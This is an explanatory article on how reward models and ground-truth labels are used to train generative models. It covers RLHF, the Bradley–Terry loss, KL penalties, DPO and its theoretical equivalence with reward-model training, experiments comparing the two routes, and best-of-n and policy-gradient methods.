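# Training generative models from reward models or from ground-truth labels

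## What are reward models and ground-truth labels, and where does each enter training?

A generative model is a machine-learning model that produces text, images, code or other output, usually in response to a prompt. Developers train it in stages. The early stages give it broad abilities, and the later ones steer it toward outputs people want, such as a correct answer or a picture that matches its caption. To steer it, developers need a signal of which outputs are good. They can take that signal directly from labels, which are recorded examples or judgements of good output. They can also use the labels to train a second model, called a reward model, to score outputs, and then train the generative model to produce outputs that score well.

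The generator is the generative model being trained. Reinforcement learning researchers call it the policy. Much of the published work on reward models concerns language models, which produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and software draws one and appends it to the text.

### The usual training sequence

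Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text, mostly from the web. A pretrained model can continue a text but does not reliably answer a question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, illustrates this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The pretrained Llama 3.1 405B continued with George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida, a gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built by training Llama 3.1 further, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

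The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts paired with good outputs and train the model to reproduce those outputs. The objective is still next-token prediction, but developers usually compute the loss only on the output tokens, so that the model learns to answer prompts rather than write them.

The reward model enters training after SFT. The standard example is InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from its pretrained model GPT-3. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors and used their written answers to some 13,000 prompts for SFT. The contractors also ranked sets of model outputs for 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a reward model to predict those rankings. The last stage, reinforcement learning, used 31,000 prompts with no human labels. The generator wrote an output,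 the reward model scored it, and an algorithm adjusted the generator to make high-scoring outputs more probable. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Christiano and colleagues used an earlier version in 2017 to train agents on Atari games, using human choices between clips of play.

Later recipes have more stages. Tülu 3, from 2024, used about a million SFT examples and about a million preference pairs, then a small reinforcement-learning run on roughly 10,000 prompts whose answers a program could check. The training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that reasons at length before answering, centred on this kind of reinforcement learning. By 2026 several laboratories were training separate specialist models and merging them at the end, though Lambert stresses that recipes still vary widely. Image models now follow a similar order. *Visual Generation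 in the New Era* (2026) compares ten technical reports released between April 2025 and April 2026 and finds the same four stages in all of them: pretraining, continued training on further data, SFT and reinforcement learning.

### What "ground truth" refers to

A ground-truth label is a label that developers treat as correct for training. It can be a demonstration, which is an example of a good output, typically written by a person. It can also be a preference comparison, a record of which of two outputs to the same prompt is better. A third kind is a checkable answer, which a program can use to test an output, such as the final number of a maths problem or a set of tests that code must pass.

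Developers want the generator's outputs to be good. The true reward is how good those outputs actually are, and nobody observes it directly. Any score used in its place during training is a proxy reward.

A generator fine-tuned on demonstrations can get worse at predicting held-out demonstrations while getting better at writing answers people prefer. When Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned InstructGPT on contractors' answers, its predictions of held-out answers began to get worse after a single pass through the data. They trained for sixteen passes because longer training raised both the reward model's scores and human preference ratings.

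Preference comparisons can also differ from what users or developers want. The contractors were not the users who had sent in the prompts, so they had to guess what each user wanted. They agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so a second labeller would have reversed about one label in four. During training the labellers put helpfulness first, but for the final evaluations the team asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because "this is what we really care about". Ouyang and colleagues therefore claim only to have matched the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labellers and researchers, and not "human values" in any broader sense.

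Labels based on checkable answers are much less open to dispute, but they reflect only what was checked. If only the final answer is checked, a solution that reaches the right number by faulty reasoning will be labeled correct.

It also matters who or what produced the label. InstructGPT's demonstrations and rankings came from people, while Tülu 3's SFT examples came largely from other language models, including GPT-4o. Many developers now prompt a language model to pick the better of two outputs instead of paying a person to do it. Because human judgement is expensive, some researchers who study reward models treat a large reward model, called a gold model, as the true reward and measure everything against it. Its judgements are consistent and cheap, which makes controlled experiments possible, but they are a model's outputs and don't measure what people prefer, even when papers call them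 "ground truth".

### How a reward model learns from comparisons

A reward model for text is usually built from a language model. Ouyang and colleagues took their SFT model, removed the final layer, which turns the model's internal state into probabilities for the next token, and trained the rest to output a single number for a prompt and response. In the common implementation that Lambert describes, a small linear layer converts the internal state at the last token of the output into the score. Because the language model has already learned English, it only has to learn from the comparisons which features of a text go with a labeller's approval.

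The labels contain no scores, however, only choices. To get from choices to scores, developers rely on a statistical model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assigns each item a positive strength p, and the probability that a judge prefers item i to item j is p_i / (p_i + p_j). If each strength is written as the exponential of a score, p = e^r, the same probability becomes

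P(i preferred to j) = σ(r_i − r_j), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ, the logistic function, turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Training then adjusts the reward model so that the choices people actually made come out as probable as possible. For one comparison, the quantity to minimise is the Bradley–Terry loss:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

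Suppose the reward model gives the chosen output a score of 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model predicts that a labeller would prefer the chosen output 82% of the time. The loss is −log 0.82, or about 0.20. If the labeller had chosen the other output, the same scores would have given a loss of about 1.70, and training would have adjusted them much more strongly, pushing them toward each other. If the two scores were equal, the predicted probability would be 50% and the loss would be 0.69.

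The loss depends only on the difference between the two outputs' scores, so adding 100 to both would not change the prediction. The labels therefore don't set a zero point for the scale. InstructGPT's developers had to choose one, and they shifted all scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero. Because every comparison is between two outputs for the same prompt, adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt would not change the loss either. So the labels don't establish that a cooking answer scored 2.0 is better than a legal answer scored 1.0.

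The more labellers agree on which of two outputs is better, the larger the gap between the scores that minimize the loss. If three labellers in four prefer output A to output B, the average loss is lowest when A scores log 3, or about 1.10, above B. If all of them prefer A, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so the formula sets no limit on the gap. In practice, the size of the model, the other comparisons and a short training run keep the scores from growing too far apart.

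Comparisons also repeat information. A labeller who ranks K outputs yields K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so InstructGPT's rankings of four to nine outputs gave between 6 and 36 pairs each. When the team shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted (it fitted its training examples at the expense of new ones) within one pass. Keeping all the pairs from one prompt in a single training step fixed this. In a separate test, the team trained reward models on four-fifths of the labellers at a time. These models predicted the choices of labellers in the training groups 72.4% of the time and those of the remaining labellers 69.6% of the time. The first figure is almost as high as the rate at which the labellers agreed with one another, so the missing 28% can't be attributed to reward model error alone.

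Developers can also train a reward model on outputs marked correct or incorrect instead of on preferences. The model then predicts the probability that a solution is right, and training it doesn't need paired comparisons. Researchers call this an outcome reward model, or sometimes a verifier, a word that also covers ordinary programs that check answers. A process reward model scores each step of a solution separately. Some developers prompt a language model to compare or grade outputs in words instead of producing a scalar score.

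A reward model returns a number for any text, including text unlike anything a labeller saw. In an older Interconnects post, *Why reward models are key for alignment*, Lambert fed a publicly available reward model a sentence one word at a time. The fragment "I love to walk the dog, what do you" scored 2.38, and the finished question, "I love to walk the dog, what do you like?", scored 1.30. This was a single example from a weak model, and he expected the large laboratories' models to be much better. But the comparisons in a typical dataset are between complete answers, so a reward model gets little training on unfinished sentences.

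### Training the generator against the score

In SFT, the generator produces no outputs during training, and the loss depends on the probability it assigns to a fixed set of outputs. In reinforcement learning, the generator produces the outputs, and the reward on them determines the update. Outputs sampled from the current generator are on-policy. As training changes the generator, the reward model has to score outputs increasingly unlike those that labellers compared. InstructGPT's developers could collect new comparisons on the newest generator's outputs and refit the reward model, but most of their comparisons came from SFT models.

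This drift is one reason developers do not let the generator pursue the score freely. They keep a frozen copy of an earlier version, usually the SFT model, and subtract a penalty as the new generator departs from it. The frozen copy is the reference model. The standard measure of departure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. With x for a prompt, y for an output, π(y|x) for the probability that the generator gives that output and π_ref(y|x) for the probability that the reference model gives it, training maximises the average, over the generator's own outputs, of

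r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ).

The average of the logarithm is the KL divergence. It is zero when the two models give identical probabilities and positive otherwise. The number β sets how much the reward falls as the generator departs from the reference model. If the generator gives an output four times the probability that the reference model does, the logarithm is about 1.39, and with β at 0.1 the output loses 0.14 from its reward. An output that the reference model would almost never write loses much more, so training favours it only if its score is high enough to offset the loss.

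Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations still used this penalty in 2026. Its main purpose is to limit overoptimization, where the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward falls. Training on checkable answers also uses penalties of this sort, but Lambert notes in *Lecture 10* that the best practices there are different.

### The routes from labels to generator

A reader who knows these parts can follow a label from when someone records it to when it changes the generator.

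Labels can train the generator directly, without a separate reward model. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does this with demonstrations, and direct preference optimization (DPO) does it with preference comparisons. Labels can also train a reward model, which then scores the generator's outputs during reinforcement learning, as in InstructGPT. At that stage, the generator learns only what the reward model has retained from the labels, but the reward model can score any number of new outputs. Finally, labels can be used to compute the reward without a reward model. The generator writes a new output, and a program compares it with the known answer or runs the tests. The result is called a verifiable reward.

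| Kind of label | Used on the generator directly | Used to fit a reward model | Used as the reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Demonstration | SFT | Rarely; InstructGPT used them to set the zero of the scale | No |
| Preference comparison | DPO | Bradley–Terry loss | No, since it covers only the two outputs compared |
| Checkable answer | SFT on outputs that pass the check | Outcome reward model | Verifiable reward |

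Every prompt in the reinforcement-learning data for the language model Mellum 2 had an unambiguous programmatic check, so its developers used verifiable rewards. According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), this meant they didn't need a reward model "whose noise could dominate the gradient signal", which is the information the algorithm uses to change the generator. Few developers of general-purpose assistants have such a check for every prompt. DeepSeek-R1's last training stage, for example, used verifiable rewards for reasoning problems and reward models fitted to preferences for the rest.

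## Why not train the generator directly on the labels?

A preference comparison covers only two outputs, while reinforcement learning needs a reward for every new output the generator produces. People cannot label outputs fast enough, so developers fit a reward model to the labels they have and use it to score new outputs.

This practical argument explains why reinforcement learning on human judgements needs a reward model, but not why developers should use reinforcement learning instead of just training the generator on the labels.

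### Early results with learned rewards

The practical case for using a reward model predates chatbots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots. Such agents need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far more than people could watch and score. The team showed people pairs of clips one or two seconds long and asked which was better. Each comparison took three to five seconds. The team fitted a reward model to the answers, trained the agent on the model's scores, and kept collecting comparisons as the agent improved. People judged less than 1% of what the agents did.

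The team hid each task's programmed reward, such as the game score, from the agent and treated it as the true reward when measuring results. With 700 comparisons, agents on eight robot tasks came close to agents trained on the programmed reward. The Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons per game, some agents matched ordinary reinforcement learning, but the one playing Qbert never got past the first level. Labels for one game cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, and computing cost about $25.

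A learned reward also allowed training on tasks that people can recognise but not perform or program. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which were collected in under an hour. Nobody had a formula for a good backflip or could easily have demonstrated one with that body.

However, Christiano and colleagues had to keep collecting comparisons throughout training. When they collected them all at the start, the reward model learned only part of the game from the early clips. As a result, some Pong agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played endless rallies.

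Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, applied the method to much larger language models than earlier work had. They fine-tuned models on about 123,000 Reddit posts to reproduce the short summaries that the posts' writers had added. Then they collected 64,832 human comparisons between summaries, fitted a reward model to them and trained the generator against it. Labellers preferred the summaries from the resulting model, which had 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), to the Reddit writers' own 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger, trained only on the writers' summaries, the figure was 43%.

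"Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" gives three reasons why imitation might fall short. The supervised fine-tuning loss treats a made-up fact much like an unusual synonym, since the human writer used neither. It also rewards the generator for imitating bad demonstrations along with good ones. And a generator trained only on human text was never trained to continue its own text, which may already contain mistakes.

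The reward-trained models did better partly because they wrote longer summaries. Length accounted for about a third of the gap between the two 6.7-billion-parameter models. The two methods also received unequal labelling effort. The comparisons took thousands of hours of labellers' time, and Stiennon and colleagues could not afford an equivalent quantity of high-quality demonstrations for the other method.

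In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) compared two ways to train on problems with checkable answers. As a baseline, they fine-tuned GPT-3 models on 7,500 school maths problems with human-written solutions. For the alternative, they fine-tuned a generator briefly, sampled 100 solutions to each training problem and marked each solution right or wrong by its final answer. This gave them about 750,000 labelled solutions from 7,500 known answers. They trained a reward model, which they called a verifier, on these solutions. For each test problem, they sampled 100 solutions from the generator and kept the one the verifier scored highest.

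This raised accuracy about as much as making the generator 30 times larger. It didn't help when the training set was small, apparently because the verifier memorized particular answers instead of learning to recognize correct reasoning. It also stopped helping when the pool grew beyond 400 solutions, since a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that scores well. The verifier only chose among finished solutions, and Cobbe and colleagues never used its scores to train the generator.

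These experiments show that learned rewards work, but they don't isolate what the reward model contributed. Stiennon's team switched from demonstrations to comparisons at the same time as they changed the training method. Cobbe's team compared one attempt per problem with the best of 100. Christiano's team compared their agents with agents trained on the programmed reward, not with agents trained directly on the same comparisons. A fair test would use the same labels for both methods.

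### A reward model cannot add information

There is a reason to expect such a test to favour direct training. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, start from a result in information theory called the data-processing inequality. Suppose X influences Y, and someone computes Z from Y without looking at X again. Then Z can carry no more information about X than Y does:

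I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y),

where I, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. Let X be what the labellers value, Y the comparisons they made and Z a reward model fitted to those comparisons. The reward model can lose some of what the comparisons reveal about the labellers, but it can't add to it.

Sampling new outputs from the generator doesn't help either, because no person has judged them, even if scoring them all with the reward model makes the result look like a much larger dataset.

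The inequality assumes that the reward model learns only from the labels. In practice, developers build the reward model from a pretrained language model, which has learned a great deal from other text. The reward model may supply knowledge that the generator lacks if its pretrained model is better than the generator's, but it loses this advantage if both start from the same one.

### How DPO removes the reward model

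Until 2023, a developer with preference comparisons had a more practical reason to fit a reward model, since reinforcement learning required one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov et al., 2023) introduced a method, DPO, that avoids this requirement by training the generator on comparisons with an ordinary supervised loss.

The derivation begins with the usual reinforcement-learning objective, in which the generator π earns the reward r(x, y) minus a penalty, weighted by β, for departing from the reference model π_ref. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out, this problem has an exact solution:

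π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The best generator's probability for each output is proportional to the reference model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward. Dividing these products by Z(x), their sum over all possible outputs to the prompt x, makes the probabilities add up to one. Nobody can compute Z(x) for a language model, because the sum runs over every possible text.

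DPO avoids the sum by solving the equation for the reward:

r(x, y) = β · log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x).

The Bradley–Terry loss uses only the difference between the rewards of two outputs to the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same β · log Z(x), so it cancels. With y⁺ for the chosen output and y⁻ for the rejected one, what remains is

loss = −log σ( β · log( π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x) ) − β · log( π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x) ) ).

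Everything in this formula is a probability that the generator or the reference model can compute for a given text, so training needs no sampling and no separate reward model.

At the start, the generator and the reference model are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69, the same as for a reward model that scores the two outputs equally. Suppose β is 0.1 and training continues until the formula gives the labeller's choice a probability of 82%, which takes a reward difference of 1.5. The two logarithms must then differ by 15, so the chosen output has become about 3.3 million times more probable relative to the rejected one. If each output has 100 tokens, this can come from the chosen output's tokens becoming about 8% more probable on average and the rejected output's about 7% less.

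A generator trained this way therefore also contains a reward model. Its score for an output, called the implicit reward, measures how much more probable training has made that output.

### When both routes should end at the same generator

Swamy and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, fitting a reward model and then training a generator against it produces the same generator as training directly on the labels. Each stage of training must find the best solution, and the reward model and the generator must be able to express the same set of reward functions. A generator expresses a reward through the log-probabilities it gives to outputs. In the version of the result with a reference model, which covers DPO, the network must also be able to represent the best generator.

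Direct training finds the generator whose implicit reward function best predicts the comparisons. Reward-model training fits a reward function to the same comparisons, under the same loss and among the same set of functions, so it finds the same reward function. Reinforcement learning then finds the generator that is optimal for that reward, which is the one direct training already found. This proves the result for any number of labels, whichever outputs they cover.

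In principle, real systems come close to meeting these conditions. Developers often start the reward model and the generator from the same checkpoint (a saved state of a model during training), so the two networks differ only in the last layer. Yet Swamy and colleagues cite academic, industrial and open-source comparisons in which training a reward model first worked better, and the developers of the most capable models were using that method.

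### A controlled comparison

Swamy and colleagues tested whether the gap was real by giving both routes the same comparisons, starting checkpoint and optimiser. They used the Reddit summarisation data from Stiennon's team, including about 93,000 training comparisons, and open Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. For the direct route, they used DPO to train an already fine-tuned model on the comparisons.

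For the other route, the team fitted a reward model to the same comparisons. The generator then produced 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new preference pair. The team trained the generator on these pairs, again with DPO, so the human labels reached it only through the reward model. Researchers call this online DPO because the summaries in the pairs come from the generator being trained.

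In theory the two routes should do equally well, but the reward-model route's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher. The gap stayed about the same when the team cut the number of comparisons. Longer training doesn't explain the gap, since both routes took the same number of steps. The team had also tuned ordinary DPO until it scored well above earlier published results, so the baseline wasn't weak.

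A round of online DPO improved even a generator that had already been trained with ordinary DPO on the same comparisons. The reward model had evidently learned something from the labels that direct training had not used.

GPT-4o judged summaries of 600 held-out posts, so the win rates measure a language model's preferences rather than people's. As a check that didn't rely on GPT-4o, the team also computed how well each generator fitted the human comparisons while staying close to the reference model. Training with a reward model did better on that measure too.

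### Explanations for the gap

In much of the paper, Swamy and colleagues try to rule out explanations that other researchers had proposed. One is that on-policy outputs are valuable in themselves because they show the generator its current mistakes, a view Tang and colleagues had reached after rejecting other explanations. Swamy and colleagues object that a reward model trained only on the original comparisons labelled these outputs, so the new pairs contain no new human judgement.

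The objection is weaker than it looks because the data-processing inequality limits only how much information the new pairs contain, and they could still make training easier. A half-completed sudoku may already have only one solution, but filling in more squares makes it quicker to solve. The team tested this possibility by adding prompts until the generator had nearly three times as much on-policy data, and its win rate barely changed. But the test compared a fair amount of on-policy data with a larger amount, so it doesn't show whether having some makes a difference compared with having none.

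Another explanation is coverage, meaning how much of the space of possible outputs the comparisons include. The DPO loss depends only on the probabilities of outputs in the dataset, so it doesn't directly control the probabilities of other outputs. Reinforcement learning measures the KL penalty on outputs that the generator itself produces, which is where drift would do damage. Song and colleagues proved that DPO needs broader coverage for this reason. Swamy and colleagues accept that coverage contributes but doubt that it explains the whole gap. Adding a proper KL penalty to DPO narrows the gap in published tests without closing it, and Swamy and colleagues used the same form of penalty for both methods in their own experiments.

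They also tested whether reward models help only because they make better use of varied data. The original comparisons covered summaries from many models, so the team built a narrower dataset using only summaries from their own fine-tuned model, with GPT-4o choosing the winners instead of human labellers. A round of online DPO still improved on the generator that ordinary DPO had produced, which counts against that explanation.

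One result from the same experiment favours the on-policy explanation. When online DPO began from the fine-tuned model, again on summarisation, it only matched ordinary DPO. The authors expected this, because both methods were now training on samples from the same model and differed only in who had labelled them. But it means the gap between the two routes largely closed once the labelled outputs came from the generator's own starting point. Some of the 10 to 12 points in the main experiment may therefore have come from which model produced the outputs.

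Finally, reward models might generalise better to unfamiliar outputs. The team compared a separate reward model with the implicit reward of a DPO-trained generator. The separate model was better at picking the best of many new summaries, but it was also better at predicting held-out comparisons like those in the training data. Its advantage on new summaries could follow from its advantage on familiar data. We would then still need to explain why two nearly identical networks, trained on the same comparisons, differ on familiar data.

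### Judging may be easier to learn than generating

The authors' explanation is that recognising a good output can be simpler than producing one. Computer scientists call this difference a generation-verification gap. For example, a Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Anyone can check a proposed route quickly by following it, but nobody knows a fast method for finding one in every network, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

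Language models have a similar difficulty. A generator has to give a probability to each next token, and the right probability depends on everything that could follow, whereas a reward model only scores the finished text. Someone judging paths through a maze only needs to learn that paths that reach the exit are better than those that don't, while someone walking the maze has to know the right turn at every junction. DPO trains the generator's token probabilities directly, so the generator has to learn which tokens to favor at each step, even though DPO's loss has the same form as a reward model's.

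This alone would not break the equivalence theorem. If the two networks can express the same functions, neither has fewer candidates to search through. The argument also needs the premise that neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples than complex ones. There is a good deal of evidence for this, though researchers disagree about the cause. If it holds, training finds a simple reward function that fits the comparisons, and reinforcement learning then finds the best generator for that reward. Together, the two steps search only among generators that are optimal for some simple reward, while direct training searches among all generators.

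Swamy and colleagues prove that direct training would do just as well if developers could restrict it to that smaller set of generators. The only known way to impose that restriction is to fit a reward model first. Their account also explains how training through a reward model can work better even though it creates no information. With limited labels, direct training fails to find the best generator, and fitting a reward model first makes the search easier. With unlimited labels, the advantage should disappear.

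Summary quality seems fairly simple to judge. A reward model much smaller than the generator picked the best of several summaries almost as well as one of the same size, and a much larger one did no better. In mathematics, Cobbe's team had similarly found that a large generator with a small verifier did far better than a small generator with a large verifier. They suspected that the verifier was relying on fairly coarse cues.

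If this explanation is right, training with a reward model should lose its advantage on tasks where generating is no harder than judging. Swamy and colleagues made two such tasks.

One test limited the summaries to two words. Choosing such a short output is hardly more complex than scoring it, and online DPO now beat ordinary DPO by at most about one percentage point. GPT-4o wrote the training pairs, chose the winners, supplied the reference summaries and judged the results, so the test involved no human judgements.

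In the other, they replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, a formula that measures how many of a summary's words appear, in order, in a human-written reference. A reward model would need each post's reference text to score summaries this way, and a generator that had the reference could copy it. Online DPO did not improve the score, although a second pass of ordinary DPO raised it slightly, so there was still room to improve.

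### How far the evidence goes

Both results matched the predictions, but both could have other causes. A generator that writes two-word summaries at a low sampling temperature (a setting that favours the most probable tokens) will often repeat itself, so the best and worst of its 25 attempts may be nearly the same. Online DPO would then have little to learn from. In the ROUGE-L case, the reward model doesn't have access to the reference for a new post, so it may have predicted the scores badly. We wouldn't expect training against a bad reward model to help, regardless of whether judging is easier than generating.

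The scope is also narrow. The largest model had 6.9 billion parameters, nearly all the tests used Reddit summaries, and GPT-4o replaced human judges throughout. The reward-model method used one batch of samples followed by DPO, while InstructGPT's developers used continuous reinforcement learning. The paper predicts that the gap will grow on longer tasks that require planning, but does not test this.

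*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) proves that a generator's implicit reward can identify correct answers without the generator learning to produce them. This challenges a related argument, that implicit rewards are inaccurate because the generator must learn to do both. A generator's implicit reward can rank every correct answer above every wrong one by a margin δ while the total probability of correct answers rises by no more than a factor of exp(δ/β). With β at 0.1 and a margin of 0.5, that factor is about 148. If the reference model gives a correct answer once in a billion attempts, the trained generator could rank answers perfectly and still be right only about 148 times in a billion.

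An experiment with Hamiltonian cycles confirmed this. A one-billion-parameter model trained on pairs of valid and invalid routes generated no valid routes, even though its implicit reward ranked 99.3% of new pairs correctly, slightly better than a separate reward model at 98.0%.

Razin and colleagues instead attribute the weakness of implicit rewards to their dependence on exact wording. A separate reward model scores a text using the network's internal representation of it, and texts with similar meanings tend to have similar representations. An implicit reward is computed from the probabilities of the specific tokens in the text. Training that makes "yes" more probable at some point in an answer may make "certainly" less probable there, which can lower the reward for an answer with the same meaning.

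In a small test, the team trained separate reward models and implicit rewards on answers that agreed or disagreed with a statement, then paraphrased the answers. The separate reward models ranked every paraphrased pair correctly, while the implicit rewards got about 2% right, far worse than guessing. With six models of up to eight billion parameters and ordinary chat data, separate reward models were usually more accurate on paraphrased or translated answers, but implicit rewards did as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code.

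This undermines the claim that DPO ranks outputs badly because it has to learn to generate. It is less of a problem for Swamy and colleagues, whose claim is about how many labels it takes to find a good generator. The Hamiltonian experiment measured ranking, and a generator that ranks routes almost perfectly but can't produce one doesn't support training on comparisons alone. Still, sensitivity to wording could explain why the separate reward model in the summarisation experiments predicted comparisons better, even if judging isn't simpler than generating. Both accounts may be partly right.

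### When DPO should win

*Direct Preference Optimization* reports that DPO matches or outperforms reinforcement learning with almost no tuning, though the paper leaves open how well the trained generator performs on unfamiliar inputs. DPO is also cheaper and simpler to run. Stiennon's team needed about 320 GPU-days (the equivalent of one graphics processor running for 320 days) to train their larger model with reinforcement learning. For a developer with a limited budget, a small improvement in performance may not justify that expense.

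Theory also gives conditions under which DPO should produce the better generator. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) analyses training with unlimited labels and perfect training when the reward model cannot express the true reward, the generator cannot express the best behaviour, or both.

| Reward model can express the true reward | Generator can express the best behaviour | Outcome with unlimited labels |
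| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | Both routes reach the best generator |
| Yes | No | The reward-model route does at least as well as DPO, and sometimes better |
| No | Yes | DPO does at least as well as the reward-model route, and sometimes better |
| No | No | Either can win; they tie if both networks can express the same rewards |

When the generator is the weak part, it can't fit all the comparisons. DPO trains it to predict the labelled pairs as well as possible, while reinforcement learning trains it to get the most reward from the outputs it will actually write, which is what developers care about. Online DPO doesn't remove DPO's disadvantage in the cases Shi and colleagues analyse. When the reward model is the weak part, reinforcement learning passes its errors into the generator. DPO avoids those errors because it doesn't use a separate reward model.

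They add that a generator is more likely to be the weak part than a reward model of the same size, because its token probabilities have to account for every continuation. This agrees with the maze argument and would help explain how OpenAI could train the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT with a six-billion-parameter reward model.

The experiments that checked the table used GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) and comparisons about safety. A gold model, another GPT-2 Large trained to recognise harmless text, stood in for the true reward, so these results don't measure human preferences. The reward-model route did better when half of the generator's layers were frozen, and DPO did better when only the last part of the reward model was trained.

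Published comparisons seem to follow the same pattern. Shi and colleagues cite studies by Ivison and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues in which reinforcement learning beat DPO when it had a good reward signal. They suggest that DPO did well in its original paper partly because the competing reward model was weak. This interpretation came after the results were known, and the studies differ in many ways besides reward quality.

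Their analysis of limited labels is less conclusive than it seems. In their task, outputs have two tokens and the reward depends on only k of a text's d features. A reward model can exploit this, and its error shrinks in proportion to k · log(d)/n, where n is the number of comparisons. DPO mixes the reward with the reference model's probabilities, which hides the simple structure, so its error shrinks only as d/n. If 50 of 1,000 features matter, the reward model would need about a third as many comparisons as DPO, ignoring constants.

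But that rate belongs to an estimator that restricts the reward model to k features, and this estimator is generally impractical to compute when d is large. For a practical estimator, the paper guarantees only an error of order √(k · log(d)/n), which shrinks more slowly as labels accumulate. This guarantee is worse than d/n once n exceeds roughly d², which is also when the lower limit on DPO's error applies. So the proof shows that a reward model could make better use of labels, but not that ordinary training achieves this. An experiment gives more direct evidence. When the team trained GPT-2 Large on between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons, a separate reward model learned the preferences better than DPO's implicit reward did, and its lead was larger with fewer comparisons.

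In this theory, the method that learns the better reward function also produces the better generator, whether that function is a separate model or is implicit in the generator's own probabilities. A developer with a fixed set of comparisons can get some idea of which method will do better by holding some comparisons back, training a reward model and a generator on the rest, and checking which predicts the held-out choices more accurately.

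## How does a reward model's score train a generator, and why do pipelines train several?

Developers can use a reward model's scores to improve a generator's outputs in several ways, most of which change the generator's weights (parameters). These methods use the scores differently, so the same scoring mistake has different effects in each.

### Picking the best of several samples

Best-of-n uses a reward model's scores without changing the generator's weights. The generator writes n outputs for a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. Cobbe's team used their verifier this way to choose among maths solutions. Every answer takes n attempts, so the method needs extra compute each time it is used.

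Suppose one output in 100 contains an invented citation, and the reward model always scores such outputs above the rest. The best of 16 samples then has the flaw whenever any of the 16 does, which happens 1 − 0.99^16, or about 15%, of the time. Best-of-n can make an output at most n times as probable, but that can still make a rare flaw much more common. Because best-of-n doesn't change the generator, replacing the reward model solves the problem.

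In filtered fine-tuning, also called rejection sampling, developers run best-of-n on many prompts, or keep every output that scores above a cut-off, and then train the generator on the kept outputs with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The generator learns to produce in one attempt the kind of output that used to take many attempts.

The generator learns the flaw in the same way. If it reproduced its new training data exactly, 15% of its outputs would contain an invented citation. A second round of sampling 16, keeping the best and fine-tuning would raise that to 92%. In practice, reward models are less consistent and fine-tuning copies the data less exactly, but each round still starts with a generator that has learned the previous round's mistakes.

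The fine-tuning loss doesn't use the scores, so an output that barely passed the cutoff counts as much as an excellent one, and the generator learns nothing from the rejected outputs. A scoring error of any size is harmless unless it moves an output across the cutoff, but even a tiny error that does so can make a bad output a training example.

Some filters combine checkable answers with a model's judgement. According to *DeepSeek* (2025), a review of the Chinese company's models, DeepSeek-R1's developers used rejection sampling to collect 600,000 reasoning samples from an intermediate version of the model. They used DeepSeek-V3, an earlier language model, to filter the samples that rules couldn't verify.

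### Reinforcement learning with a policy gradient

In reinforcement learning, both the size of the scores and their ranking matter. For one prompt, the generator's average reward is the sum of π(y) · r(y) over all outputs y, where π(y) is the probability of output y and r(y) is its score. To raise this average, developers need its gradient, which measures how a small change to each of the generator's weights would affect it.

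They can't get the gradient by tracing how each weight changes the text, because drawing a token is an all-or-nothing choice. Policy-gradient methods use the fact that the weights affect the average only through the probabilities. The gradient of π(y) equals π(y) times the gradient of log π(y), so

∇ Σ π(y) r(y) = Σ π(y) · r(y) · ∇ log π(y).

The right-hand side is an average over the generator's own outputs, so sampling can estimate it. For each sampled output, the algorithm finds the change in weights that would make that output more probable and multiplies the change by the score.

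In practice, developers first subtract a baseline, such as the average score, from each reward. This doesn't change the gradient on average, since the probabilities always add up to one, but it makes the estimate much less noisy. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) uses GRPO, an algorithm that takes the baseline from a group of outputs for the same prompt.

Suppose four answers to a prompt are equally good and should all score 1, but the reward model gives the first one 3. The average score is 1.5, and subtracting this baseline gives the first answer a weight of +1.5 and the other three −0.5 each. With correct scores, all four weights would have been zero and the generator would not have changed. The error instead trains it toward the first answer and away from three equally good ones. If the reward model had overrated all four answers by 2, subtracting the baseline would have removed the error, so the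 harm comes from errors that differ between answers to the same prompt.

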